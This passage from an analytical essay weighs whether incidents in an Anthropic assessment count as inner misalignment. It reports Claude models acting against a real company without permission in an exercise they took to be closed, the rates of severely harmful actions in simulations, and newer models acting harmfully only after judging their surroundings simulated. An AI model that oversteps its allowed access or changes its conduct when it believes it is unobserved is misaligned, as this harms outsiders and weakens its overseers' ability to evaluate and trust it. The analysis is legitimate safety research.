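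Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in another of the incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real had little effect on its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic describes both models as reckless, but a claim about a proxy would have to explain each model's behaviour separately.

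| Part of the criterion | What the assessment states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system, x | Names three Claude models and describes a fourth, an internal research model | Whether one claim can cover all four |
| Training conditions, C | Describes some training tasks and their effects | Which parts of training caused the behaviour |
| Target objective, y | Says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail | Whether y is solving the exercise, staying within its limits or avoiding harm |
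| First condition | Shows that extra tasks about limits reduce biased reasoning | Whether continued training would lead the model to maximise any stated y |
| Changed conditions, C′ | Describes a supposedly closed exercise with access to the real internet | How often similar conditions arise in ordinary use |
| Competence under C′ | Documents long and skilful sequences of actions | Little |
| Pursuit of a proxy, z | Tests several explanations by editing the transcripts | Which objective best predicts all the results |

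Most of the remaining questions depend on the choice of y. According to Anthropic, the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. If y is solving the exercise, they pursued it, and there is no inner misalignment with respect to y. If y is solving the exercise without harming outsiders, they fell short, but a claim of inner misalignment must also show that their training led towards this y. It is doubtful that Mythos 5's training did. Anthropic had removed some early tasks about limits from it, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake. Under Collman's first condition, a model that behaves badly by any reasonable standard is not inner misaligned if the cause is that its training gave it too little feedback about that standard.

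Later models give some evidence about the effects of training with more of this feedback. In simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. The simulations therefore can't fully reproduce the C′ of the incidents, in which the same statement was false.
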